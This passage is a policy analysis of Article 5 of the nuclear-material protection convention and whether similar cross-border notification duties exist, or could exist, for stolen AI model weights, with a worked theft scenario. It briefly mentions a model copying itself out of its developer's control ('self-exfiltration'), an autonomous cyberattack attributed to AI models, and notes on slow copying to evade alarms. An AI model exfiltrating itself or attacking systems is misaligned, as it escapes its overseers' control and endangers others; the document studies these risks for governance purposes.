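Most of the 4,626 incidents would not have called for a notice under Article 5. Only about 14% involved nuclear material, or roughly 650 in 33 years, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Another 60% involved other radioactive material, and the rest contaminated goods or other items. Most of the items reported stolen or missing were radioactive sources used in industry, medicine or the analysis of materials, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*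 (2026). Article 5 does not cover those sources.

Even the 650 is too high, because the ITDB counts thorium as nuclear material and the convention does not. The ITDB also covers much more than theft, including improperly discarded scrap, shipments without the right papers, and lost items that turned up again.

The 359 incidents with a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use are more likely to have triggered the duty, but they include frauds. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* page explains that states can report someone who offers harmless material for sale as if it were nuclear. Someone who sells lead as plutonium has not taken any nuclear material, so Article 5 does not apply.

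The ITDB lists 730 thefts and attempted thefts of all kinds. If nuclear material made up the same share of thefts as of all incidents, there would have been about 100 cases, or three a year worldwide. The true figure is probably lower, because thieves mostly take devices they can sell or scrap, and a government might reasonably think that some of these cases concerned no other state. Seizures from smugglers would add to the number, since the smuggled material usually came from an earlier theft. Overall, there have more likely been dozens of occasions for a notice since 1993 than thousands.

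Public records fit this estimate. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) compiles a separate database for NTI from official announcements and press reports. According to NTI, the center found 188 incidents in 2015, eight of which involved nuclear material, and authorities recovered the material in all eight. NTI's *2019 Archive of the CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* lists six incidents with nuclear material in 2019, none involving enough material, or the right kind, for a weapon.

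This database has a serious bias, however. NTI's *Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* reports that 86.7% of the cases in 2016 came from the United States, Canada, France, Belgium and Japan, which routinely publish incidents online. This doesn't necessarily mean that these countries lose the most material, because a theft in a more secretive country might never appear in the database.

The estimate also leaves out military material, because Article 5 excludes it. Anthony Wetherall, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, wrote in the NEA's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 98* (2016) that about 83% of the world's nuclear material is military, presumably counting only material usable in weapons.

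### Do the thefts concern other countries?

Most thefts seem to be local. States confirmed a link to trafficking in nearly 4% of the reported thefts, or about 30 cases in 33 years. A typical thief probably wants a van or a metal container and may not know that the contents are radioactive. If police find a stolen gauge in a scrapyard ten miles away, their government has no obvious reason to inform another state.

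But the published totals do not show how many thefts crossed a border, because the ITDB counts incidents "with or without crossing international borders" together. About 400 of the thefts happened during transport, and in more than 59% of those the material is still missing. Some of it could be abroad. Most of it was not nuclear material, though, so these losses matter more for the risk of dirty bombs than for explaining why there is so little public evidence of Article 5 being used.

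Few incidents in a normal year might require notification under Article 5, as the figures for 2024 show. According to the IAEA (2025), three of that year's 147 incidents were likely related to trafficking or malicious use, and there was too little information to judge another 21. Some of those 24 probably involved no nuclear material.

Rarity explains only part of the lack of public evidence. Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon have involved grams, and the last to involve kilograms was in 1994. But Article 5 has no minimum quantity, and a few grams of highly enriched uranium in a smuggler's car may be a sample from a larger stock. The Georgian and Moldovan arrests were cases of this kind. Even though such seizures are rare, one would expect a few public notices about them, and none is known.

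### Governments tell the IAEA in other ways

In most of the known incidents that might have led to an Article 5 notice, someone told the IAEA. Ukraine reported its loss of control over material in Crimea, and Russia reported drones at the Kursk plant, but neither is known to have cited the article. This pattern is the most direct evidence that governments communicate about such events through other channels.

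The ITDB is the easiest of these to use, because it has a standard form, named contacts and staff in Vienna who read what arrives. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) says the agency processed 204 of these forms between July 2024 and June 2025. In October 2024, 76 states sent representatives to a meeting of ITDB contacts in Vienna. The next month, 59 parties attended the CPPNM contacts' meeting, also in Vienna, according to the IAEA. The ITDB meeting may have drawn slightly more states because it takes place only every three years.

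A database entry is still not a notice to a concerned state, because the reporting government sends it to the IAEA and does not have to decide which of its neighbours is in danger. There is no binding deadline, and a report filed a year late cannot help anyone intercept the material at a border. The threatened state may not participate in the ITDB. At least 19 of the states bound by the convention do not, and the number is higher if any participants are not parties to it. A government that filed a report within an hour could argue that it had taken "appropriate steps" to inform the participating states, but it would be safer to contact the threatened state directly as well.

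Safeguards agreements impose a stricter duty. The IAEA's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons requires a special report "without delay" if unusual circumstances lead the state to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, more nuclear material than an agreed limit. The state must also report if a seal or other barrier has changed unexpectedly in a way that could have let someone remove material.

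This reporting requirement covers the gap negotiators left in Article 5 by dropping the word "loss". In the earlier example of the missing can, if the plutonium exceeded the agreed limit, country A would have had to send the IAEA a special report at six, two hours before it had evidence of a theft. But the IAEA generally has to keep safeguards information confidential, and country B would have no right to see the report.

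A government that has sent the IAEA a special report may feel it has met its international duty. It has told the agency everything Article 5 might have required it to, but may not have told any neighbour. This probably explains some of the missing notices, but nobody can say how many because the IAEA does not normally publish special reports.

Making a report mandatory also doesn't guarantee that a state will provide information. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) cites the article on special reports in the country's safeguards agreement. It records that Iran replied on 2 February 2026 that attacks on the country had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran also said carrying them out would be inconsistent with its essential security. Iran is not a party to the CPPNM, but its reply shows how a government can resist even a duty with a fixed recipient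 and stricter wording than Article 5.

Another channel is the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, a United Nations treaty that came into force in 2007. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) counted 122 parties to it. They must take appropriate measures to inform other states with jurisdiction "without delay" about offences and preparations for them. The convention covers radioactive sources from hospitals and industry as well as nuclear material, but its offences mostly require an intention to cause serious harm or to force someone to act, so a thief who only wants money may fall outside it.

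Police can also alert foreign colleagues through INTERPOL, the international police organisation, without waiting for a diplomat. An alert about a stolen lorry and its dangerous cargo might achieve everything Article 5 is meant to, even if the officer who sends it has never heard of the convention.

| Channel | Who receives the message | Mandatory? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 notice | States that appear to be concerned | Yes | Theft of civilian nuclear material, or a credible threat of it |
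| ITDB report | The IAEA, which informs participating states | No | Nuclear or radioactive material is outside regulatory control |
| Safeguards special report | The IAEA | Yes | A possible loss above the agreed limit, or a broken barrier |
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention | States with jurisdiction | Yes | An offence under that convention, or preparations for one |
| INTERPOL alert | Foreign police | No | Police decide that it would help |

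Of these channels, only Article 5 requires a government to warn a neighbour about an ordinary theft committed for money. The other channels can explain why governments rarely cite Article 5, but they do not replace it.

### Are there secret notices?

Some notices probably exist but remain secret. Governments can send them in confidence, and a warning can satisfy Article 5 without mentioning it. If a Moldovan official phoned a counterpart in another country about seized uranium, the call would comply with the convention even if neither of them thought about the treaty, and it would leave no document citing Article 5.

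This makes the explanation almost impossible to test from outside. The public would see much the same thing whether governments sent no notices or a steady flow of confidential ones. The countries that publish incidents online are little help, because their entries about thefts do not normally include the messages the government sent abroad.

But secrets kept for a long time tend to come out, because smuggling cases reach the courts and retired officials write books. If governments had formally invoked Article 5 hundreds of times since 1987, some of those notices would probably have become public. The absence of public notices is a modest reason to think that formal notices are rare. It is much weaker evidence about informal telephone calls, which are probably more common.

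### Has the wording kept governments silent?

The qualifying phrases in Article 5 give a reluctant government wide discretion over whether to inform other states, but there is no known case of a government citing them to defend its silence. This is weak evidence that governments don't rely on the phrases, since a government that nobody questions has no need to defend itself.

A better test is the duty in Article 14(1) to send the depositary the laws that give effect to the convention, because it leaves almost nothing to judgement. In July 2023, 58 of the 131 states then party to the amended convention (44%) had not sent them, according to NTI's *Strengthen Legal Frameworks to Support Nuclear Security Globally* (2023).

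If so many parties neglect a clear duty, a clearer Article 5 would probably not have produced many more notices by itself. The two duties may be too different to compare. A theft is an emergency, so a government that forgets to send a statute to Vienna might still alert its neighbour quickly. Many of the 58 also probably have no nuclear plants and little to protect. Still, inattention seems to be at least as large a problem as permissive wording.

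The number of parties that had sent in their laws doubled between the end of 2019 and 2023, to 73. During those years the IAEA was reminding parties of this duty, NTI was publishing the count, and the parties held their first review conference, in 2022. This attention seems the most likely reason for the increase, though the timing doesn't prove it. Article 5 has never had similar attention, because nobody has a comparable count to publish.

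### What the parties checked in 2022

The parties to the Amendment met in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022 to review how they were carrying out the amended convention and whether its text was still adequate. Of the 129 parties at the time, 106 attended.

The conference was a good opportunity for the parties to ask how often they had used Article 5. One of its four thematic sessions covered international co-operation, including Articles 5 and 6. The parties may have discussed real cases there, but under the rules non-governmental organisations could not attend the thematic sessions.

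The conference's outcome document, the IAEA's *Document final* (2022), deals with Article 5 in one paragraph. The parties reaffirmed the importance of strengthening co-operation, including by naming points of contact and exchanging information as the article provides. They did not report how many notices had been sent, how many parties had named a contact, or whether any warning had come too late. In another paragraph, they asked parties that had not yet sent in their laws to do so without further delay.

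They then concluded that the amended convention was adequate in the light of the prevailing situation. This conclusion does not show that the duty to inform works, because states may rarely follow even a well-written rule, and the document contains no evidence about how they had applied this one.

Another reason to give the conclusion little weight is that the parties were unlikely to criticise one another over missing notices. They did not even name the most obvious nuclear security problem of the time. Russian forces had seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on 4 March, 24 days before the conference opened, and Russia and Ukraine both attended. The document records the parties' concern about existing and emerging threats to nuclear security but does not mention the occupied plant.

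Under Article 16(2), a majority of parties can ask for further conferences at least five years apart, so the next one after the 2022 meeting could not take place before 2027. Enough parties had asked for one by the end of that meeting. In March 2026, the EU told the IAEA's board that it looked forward to preparations for the April 2027 conference (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 3*, 2026).

### Is the secrecy justified?

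Wetherall's list of weaknesses in the rules on nuclear security included "an absence of sustained information sharing", particularly about what states do at home, and a lack of binding standards and mandatory review by other states. He thought national sovereignty, secrecy and complacency limited what governments were willing to do, and that only a "watershed nuclear security event" might create the momentum to repair the system in the eight years to 2024. The seizure of Zaporizhzhia seems to be such an event, but the parties have not changed the convention since.

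The case for leaving matters to each state is that a government guards its own plants, pays for the guards, and will take the blame if they fail. In 2022, the parties affirmed that responsibility for nuclear security within a state rests entirely with that state. Some governments take this further. In September 2026, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna said in *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026) that the responsibility rests "exclusively with each State" and that the IAEA must help states when they ask.

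Secrecy protects police investigations and plant defences, and it may also encourage governments to share information. They would probably send fewer warnings, and send them later, if they expected the warnings to be published. Confidentiality may well be one reason 145 states are willing to report to the ITDB.

Sovereignty is a weak argument against telling a neighbour about stolen plutonium. In the foreword to Barrow, Bowen and colleagues' *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* (2022), Laura Holgate, a former vice president of NTI, accepts that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, but says every state has a stake in how others handle it because an incident anywhere would have effects around the world. Parties to the CPPNM accepted this to some extent when they agreed to Article 5.

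At four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, leaders made 935 national commitments, most of which they have since carried out. Holgate attributes part of this success to the expectation that each country would report its progress at the next summit. No later forum has created the same expectation. The Hiroshima survey found that countries have gradually published less about their security measures since the summits ended.

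Some other forums have also weakened. The United States and Russia could no longer jointly lead the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, and its work is suspended, according to NTI (2025). A new forum has taken its place. Officials created the Nuclear Security Contact Group to continue the summits' work, but NTI calls it "moribund". These groups gave officials who might need to send a warning a chance to get to know one another, though the groups were not designed to carry urgent warnings.

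The parties could still publish a count of notices. The IAEA already does something similar with the ITDB, keeping the details confidential and publishing totals that do not identify countries. An annual total for Article 5 might be harder to keep anonymous, because journalists could link a year's only notice to a theft they already knew about. A total covering the five years between review conferences would carry much less risk, and the parties could agree at their April 2027 meeting to collect one.

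## Who must be told today when AI model weights are stolen?

No known treaty requires a government to tell other governments when someone steals model weights in its country. Most existing rules cover what companies must report to an authority, and the state laws in California and New York apply only once a theft has led to death or injury. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a report of the theft itself, but its wording is ambiguous.

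### Has anyone stolen model weights?

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review prepared for governments, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights by December 2025, though this depends a little on what counts as theft. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum, although Meta had given them only to approved researchers. Governments hardly need a diplomatic notice about a leak like that, because they can all read about it.

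The nearest case since then happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for other businesses. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a breach in early October affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts. The Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights and treats them as stolen. The Taiwanese report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes them only as accessed without authorisation.

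If the hackers copied the weights, this was a weight theft, but probably not a very dangerous one. The models were unfinished and belonged to customers, many of whom were presumably adapting models that anyone can download. The hackers also seem to have wanted access to models rather than the weights, since Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays for the usage.

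The case is more useful as evidence of how slowly a company can learn what it has lost:

- On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It began notifying customers the next day.
- Its first public notice, on 9 October, reported no sign that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets.
- On 24 October, hackers used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach its development machines.
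- On 9 November, 34 days after the first discovery, it disclosed that incomplete models were affected.

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that one customer, the software company Notion, heard of the incident on 2 November and learned four days later that the hackers might have reached customer data. Fireworks also told the police. It is unknown whether any government then told another, though other governments had some reason to be interested, because Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had handled similar attacks on organisations in North America, South America and Asia Pacific.

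People might also call other kinds of intrusion weight theft. In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party business software and reached salary details and internal messages. Anthropic said the agents never reached model weights (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). It also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). An unnamed American official still worried that if a new start-up could get that far, Chinese hackers might soon do the same.

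Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which can pass on many of the original's abilities. It may break the developer's terms of service, but the weights never leave the developer's computers.

Companies can also be slow to warn each other. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI's models were behind a break-in there in July 2026 (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). The break-in is not known to have been a weight theft, but the delay suggests that a victim can't always rely on a voluntary warning, even from a company in the same country.

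### What companies must report

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Is theft alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including unauthorised access to weights | 5 days | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Probably |
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to or theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | No |
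| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) guides developers of the most capable general-purpose models in complying with the EU's AI Act. It defines the exfiltration of weights as their "access or transfer" from secure storage by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor", so it covers an intruder who opens the files without copying them. A company has five days to report such a breach and ten to report a death. The shorter deadline makes sense if the authorities can do more to limit the harm from a breach.

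Whether an ordinary theft counts is less certain. The five days begin when the company learns of "the involvement of their model" in the incident, and that involvement must have led to the breach, directly or indirectly. If a thief bribes an engineer to copy the weights onto a drive, the theft did not result from anything the model did. A company could also argue that the AI Act's definitions override the code's, and that the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or disruption of critical infrastructure.

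Theft alone is probably enough to require a report under the code. The code lists the exfiltration of weights as a breach that companies must report, and its definition includes theft by someone other than the model itself. It would be strange to write that definition and then exempt the most obvious kind of theft. The Commission could remove the doubt with one sentence of guidance.

The code also specifies what a report must contain, which Article 5 of the CPPNM does not. The first report must cover the dates, the chain of events, the model concerned and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A company can resolve an incident by rectifying the harm "if possible" and dealing with the remaining risks, so it could close a case of weight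 theft without recovering the stolen copy.

Companies do not have to follow the code and can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. A company that rejects the code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act, but it can more easily argue that a theft that has harmed no one is not a serious incident.

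The European rules can also require a company to report a theft to a foreign authority. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that put their models on the EU market, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code in 2025. If someone steals one of their models in California, the developer may have to tell an office in Brussels, whether or not it has told the US government. The rules are less likely to cover a model that the company uses only internally, because the Act mainly regulates models on the market.

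California's law is much narrower. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers such an incident, so discovering a theft doesn't necessarily start it. Fireworks, which mostly works on other companies' models, probably falls outside the law.

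New York's legislature first passed a broader rule. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have covered a theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the definition close to California's, which depends on injury, while keeping a shorter deadline. Companies would probably prefer the later version because injury is easier to establish than increased risk. However, the state may not hear of a theft until the best time to prepare for its consequences has passed.

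Suppose an American developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that someone has copied the weights of its best commercial model. If it signed the EU code, it should report the theft to the AI Office by 6 March. It doesn't have to tell California or New York, because nobody has been hurt. In June, criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer must report to both states once it works out that the criminals used its model, but they have no reason to reveal that. By contrast, an American nuclear plant generally has no more than an hour to report a suspected theft.

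If the developer's shares trade on an American stock exchange, the public might hear about the theft first. Federal securities rules require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, although the Attorney General can delay the disclosure on national security grounds. Foreign governments could read the disclosure, but it would be written for shareholders and need not include the technical details a government would want.

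### Does any government have to tell another?

None of these three sets of rules requires the office that receives a report to inform a foreign government. Under California's SB 53, reports go to a state emergency office, which is less suited than a foreign ministry to notifying other countries. The law lets state officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not require them to.

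The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, so it does not fill this gap. Reuters reported that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor might notice weak protection of model weights, but a company's promise to the American government does not oblige that government to tell anyone else about a theft. No bill pending in Congress is known to contain such a duty either.

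The European Union is a partial exception. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, covers cloud providers, data centres and other important businesses. When one of them reports a significant incident, the national authorities must, where appropriate, inform other affected member states "without undue delay". If weights were stolen from a French data centre, France could therefore have to warn Germany, but the directive would not require it to warn Japan. An AI developer that is not a cloud provider may also fall outside the directive.

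Existing treaties impose weaker duties. Under the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, parties must exchange information "as appropriate" about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A weight theft might qualify, but a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and many governments would treat the theft of a frontier model as a national security matter. The Council's older Budapest Convention on cybercrime fits the theft itself better because it treats breaking into a computer as a crime. Under that convention, a party "may" send another party useful information without being asked, but it does not have to.

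Proposals for stricter treaties have mostly focused on what countries may build. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement that would limit the training of powerful models and track the chips used for it. Weight theft is a problem for any such agreement, because a thief gets a powerful model without needing the chips to train it. A duty to report thefts would be a natural addition, but no published draft is known to include one modelled on Article 5.

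### A proposal for a national incident regime

The chain could at least start earlier if companies had to report a theft before it caused harm. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a way to require this in American law. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable danger. The developer might claim that the system cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in the argument would be an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest.

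This test would work quite well for stolen weights, although it was not designed only for them. Suppose a developer's case relies on filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. A thief could remove the filters, so the theft would weaken the case and the developer would have to report it. If the case instead relies on the model being too weak to help an attacker, the theft changes little and there may be nothing to report. The duty would depend on the danger the model poses and would not require anyone to have been injured.

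After a report, the agency could co-ordinate an emergency response and investigate the cause. It could also require other AI companies to improve their security, which would help if the thieves had exploited a weakness several developers shared. Ortega defends each part of the scheme by comparing it with American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

One weakness is that the developer writes the argument that later determines what it must report. A vague case would be hard to weaken, so the agency would need to insist on specific claims. The proposal also covers only publicly deployed systems, and a developer's most capable model may be unreleased. Ortega accepts that developers could in principle write such cases for internal systems too. For other countries, the larger limitation is that the duties in the proposal's summary fall on AI companies and a domestic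 agency, and none requires warning a foreign government.

### The 2024 study of stolen weights

An earlier study, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), did consider communication between countries. It examined how well the American government could handle three imagined emergencies. In the second, a developer builds a very powerful model but stops work on it because the safeguards are not ready. A foreign state then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. According to the study, this could end in catastrophe if the state loses control of the AI or uses it to attack other countries.

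Wasil and colleagues thought a government would have few options after such a theft, because nobody can undo the release of weights. They therefore argued that preparation should focus mostly on prevention. Intelligence agencies would look for signs of a planned theft, and the government might require a security lockdown of the data centre or move the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory.

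That argument supports spending more on security than on notification, but it doesn't justify having no notification at all. In the study's scenario, the countries that might be attacked include some that had nothing to do with the theft, and they could use the time to protect their networks. The study also says that dealing with a theft might take major co-ordination among everyone who holds the weights, which would be difficult if some of the governments involved did not know about the theft.

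Its last recommendation was that the United States work with other countries to ensure they could communicate quickly about AI emergencies. This concerned working channels more than a legal duty, and it did not specify who should contact whom or how soon. Other recommendations would have helped within the United States, including a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, written response plans and regular drills.

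The study is now partly out of date because it relied on an October 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers of certain powerful models to tell the federal government who held the weights and how they were protected. Later state laws gave officials in California and New York a role, but they did not replace the regular reporting to the federal government on who holds which weights.

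### Where the chain breaks

| Link | Present rule | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Company to its home government, in the United States | SB 53 and, from 2027, the RAISE Act | A theft that has injured nobody need not be reported |
| State government to federal government | California may pass reports on | Passing them on is optional |
| Company to the EU | The AI Act and its code of practice | The code is voluntary, and its wording leaves some doubt about ordinary theft |
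| One EU government to another | NIS2 Directive | It covers only some businesses and only warnings within the EU |
| Home government to other foreign governments | No specific duty known | The government may stay silent, even if the company reported the theft at once |

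## Which parts of Article 5 fit stolen weights?

The parts of Article 5 about communication between governments fit stolen weights well, but the parts about physical objects fit badly. Named contacts, early warnings and requests for help would work much as they do for plutonium. Returning what the thief took would achieve little, and a test based on radiation makes no sense for a computer file. The duty to inform states that appear "concerned" is harder to judge, because a copy of the weights can do harm in almost any country.

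### A terabyte on a server abroad

Suppose a developer in state A has trained a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It has not released the model because its safeguards are unfinished. The weights fill one terabyte. Just after midnight on 2 May, an intruder breaks into the developer's network, and at 1 a.m. starts copying the weights to a rented server in state B. At 10 a.m. on 16 May, an engineer finds a record of a large, unexplained transfer. By 4 p.m., the developer knows that the transferred file was its model.

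Suppose also that every state in the example has joined an imaginary treaty with the same text as the amended CPPNM, except that "model weights" replaces "nuclear material" and "data centre" replaces "nuclear facility".

The two-week gap is realistic. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives 14 days as the median time that intruders went undetected in the attacks the company investigated in 2025. In espionage cases the median was 122 days.

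### How fast the weights can travel

A terabyte is eight trillion bits, and a one-gigabit connection carries a billion bits per second, so the copying takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The server in B has the whole model by 03:13.

| Connection speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 7 megabits per second | 13 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
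| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |

The thief could also shrink the file first by rounding each weight from sixteen bits to four. This would cut the copying time at one gigabit per second to about 33 minutes, but it usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

These times are not much shorter than those in a nuclear theft. In the earlier example of the stolen can of plutonium, the thief's car could have crossed the border within half an hour. The larger difference is that a thief can copy the weights but cannot turn three kilograms of plutonium into more. A server that holds the weights can send a copy to a second server in 2.2 hours, and then both can send more. The thief could have eight copies in eight countries by ten that morning. If the doubling continued, there would be 1,024 copies about 22 hours after the first one arrived.

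A thief might copy the weights slowly to avoid detection. At 7 megabits per second, the transfer would use about as much capacity as one high-definition video stream, and an alarm set for unusually large transfers might miss it. But slow copying also gives defenders more time to interrupt it. A model with half its layers missing is almost useless, so the thief would gain very little if B cut the connection on the seventh day. By contrast, half of a six-kilogram haul of plutonium would still be a Category I quantity.

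### Finding someone to call in B

Article 5(1), on points of contact, needs almost no change to cover stolen weights. The United Nations already keeps a similar list for cyber incidents, the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory. According to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), 92 states had named a contact by the directory's launch on 9 May 2024. A few weeks later, the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs emailed the contacts and asked them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. The first simulation exercise followed in March 2025, and states have since agreed to hold such tests regularly. No comparable test of the IAEA's list of CPPNM contacts is known.

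Membership in the directory is voluntary, and states have not agreed on a standard template for messages. A reply within 24 hours shows that an address works, but a thief with a gigabit connection could send ten more copies of the model in that time. Some states objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on one another's conduct in cyberspace, so A would be wise to ask B for help and leave any accusation for later.

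According to a United Nations transcript, Vanuatu supported the directory but pointed out that in small governments "the same handful of officials" must often operate all such channels at once. It said confidence depends on "the certainty of what happens when one is used". In this example, B's contact would need to know in advance who can order a hosting company at night to preserve a server, and another list of telephone numbers would not help with that.

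The developer probably could not use the directory itself and would have to go through A's government. Dominioni records that states, including China and the United States, were cautious about proposals to give private companies their own contacts. Ortega proposes named "incident points of contact" at both the AI company and the government agency, with 24-hour emergency telephone lines. That would speed up the first call, which Article 5 depends on.

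### Has anyone "taken" the weights?

A thief normally deprives the owner of something, but the developer in A still has its weights. In some legal systems, this might not count as theft. In the English case of *Oxford v Moss*, reported in 1979, a student had obtained an examination paper and meant to return it. The court held that he had not stolen the confidential information in it.

Article 5 also covers "any other unlawful taking", which is probably broad enough to include copying weights. The intruder broke into a computer, which is a crime in most countries, and left with a copy he had no right to have. The duty's purpose supports this reading too, since other states are in danger because the thief has the weights, whether or not the developer has lost them. An employee who was allowed to open the file but copied it onto his own drive would be in much the same position as one who embezzles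 plutonium.

The word "unlawful" is harder to apply when a government is the thief. If B's intelligence service copied the weights on official orders, the act may have been lawful in B. A would reply that its own law applies because the computer was in A. That seems the better argument, but B would be unlikely to accept it.

A model could also copy itself out of its developer's control, without any person taking the weights. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice expects developers to guard against this "self-exfiltration". A model cannot commit a crime, so a lawyer could argue that nothing unlawful had happened. The imaginary treaty might therefore not require a warning, even though other states would want one at least as much as after an ordinary theft.

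Even where the law is clear, a developer can easily miss the theft. Nuclear operators can discover a theft by checking how much material they have, but copying weights leaves the original files in place, so a developer has to rely on records of who used its network. Companies commonly keep these records for 90 days, while Mandiant found that one stealthy type of malware had gone undetected for an average of 393 days. A developer that finds an old break-in may therefore never learn whether the intruder copied the weights.

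The CPPNM has a similar gap for missing material, but with weights the government may know that someone broke in without knowing whether they took anything.

### Warning before the facts are complete

The words "credible threat" largely close that gap. An intruder who can reach the weights poses a credible threat of theft, even if nobody can prove that he took them. A's duty to warn would then arise soon after ten in the morning on 16 May, when the engineer found the transfer, rather than on confirmation at four.

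A could send B a short message saying that someone may have copied an unreleased AI model to a specific address in B's country, and asking B to preserve the server and its records. The message would be useful even if A knew nothing about the thief. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. That was a public announcement by a company, but a government could send an equally incomplete warning in private.

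Early messages will sometimes be wrong or soon out of date, as Fireworks AI's first public notice was, so A would have to correct its first message as it learned more. Ortega cites American nuclear rules that require operators to keep the regulator informed as an incident unfolds, and Article 5(2)(b), which covers exchanging information, allows the same practice between states. A false alarm about stolen weights would also do fairly little harm. B might inconvenience an innocent customer of a hosting company, whereas a false alarm about plutonium could tie up B's border guards for days.

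### When a third state hears of the plan

Suppose that on 28 April state C's intelligence service reads a message from someone selling access to the developer's network. If A hears about it that day, the developer has over three days to shut the intruder out and may prevent the theft.

Article 5(3)(a) of the CPPNM, on threats of sabotage in another state, is a good model for this warning because it specifies which state to warn. C would know to warn A, because the developer's computers are there. Article 5(3)(a) covers sabotage rather than theft, but C would also have a duty under the theft paragraph, which applies to any party that learns of a credible threat.

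Such warnings are plausible because outsiders often know about a break-in first. In 34% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim learned of the attack from an outside organisation, and in another 14% from the attackers themselves. C might still hesitate to reveal that it reads criminals' messages, and the weak verb "decide" would give it some room to hold back.

If C later learned that the thieves planned to use the model against hospitals in state D, Article 5(3)(a) would not apply, because a hospital is not a data centre and its patients' records are not model weights. The theft paragraph would still help, because C would know of a theft and D would plainly be concerned.

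### Which governments should hear?

B counts as concerned because the server is there. The usual clues are little help in identifying other concerned states. After a theft of plutonium, a government can consider borders, roads and airports, but a thief can use stolen weights wherever there are enough computers. Thirteen AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the whole terabyte, and a thief can rent that many in many countries.

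*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a monitor could know everywhere a model runs if its weights stayed in the data centre where it was trained, or in a small number of others. The paper estimates that this would become feasible in one to five years. Once a copy has escaped, nobody knows everywhere the model runs.

A could therefore conclude that every state is concerned, or that only B is, and the wording of Article 5 supports either view. This is a serious weakness, because the less A knows about where the copy went, the more freely it can choose whom to tell. If the theft embarrassed A's government, it would have an obvious reason to tell only B.

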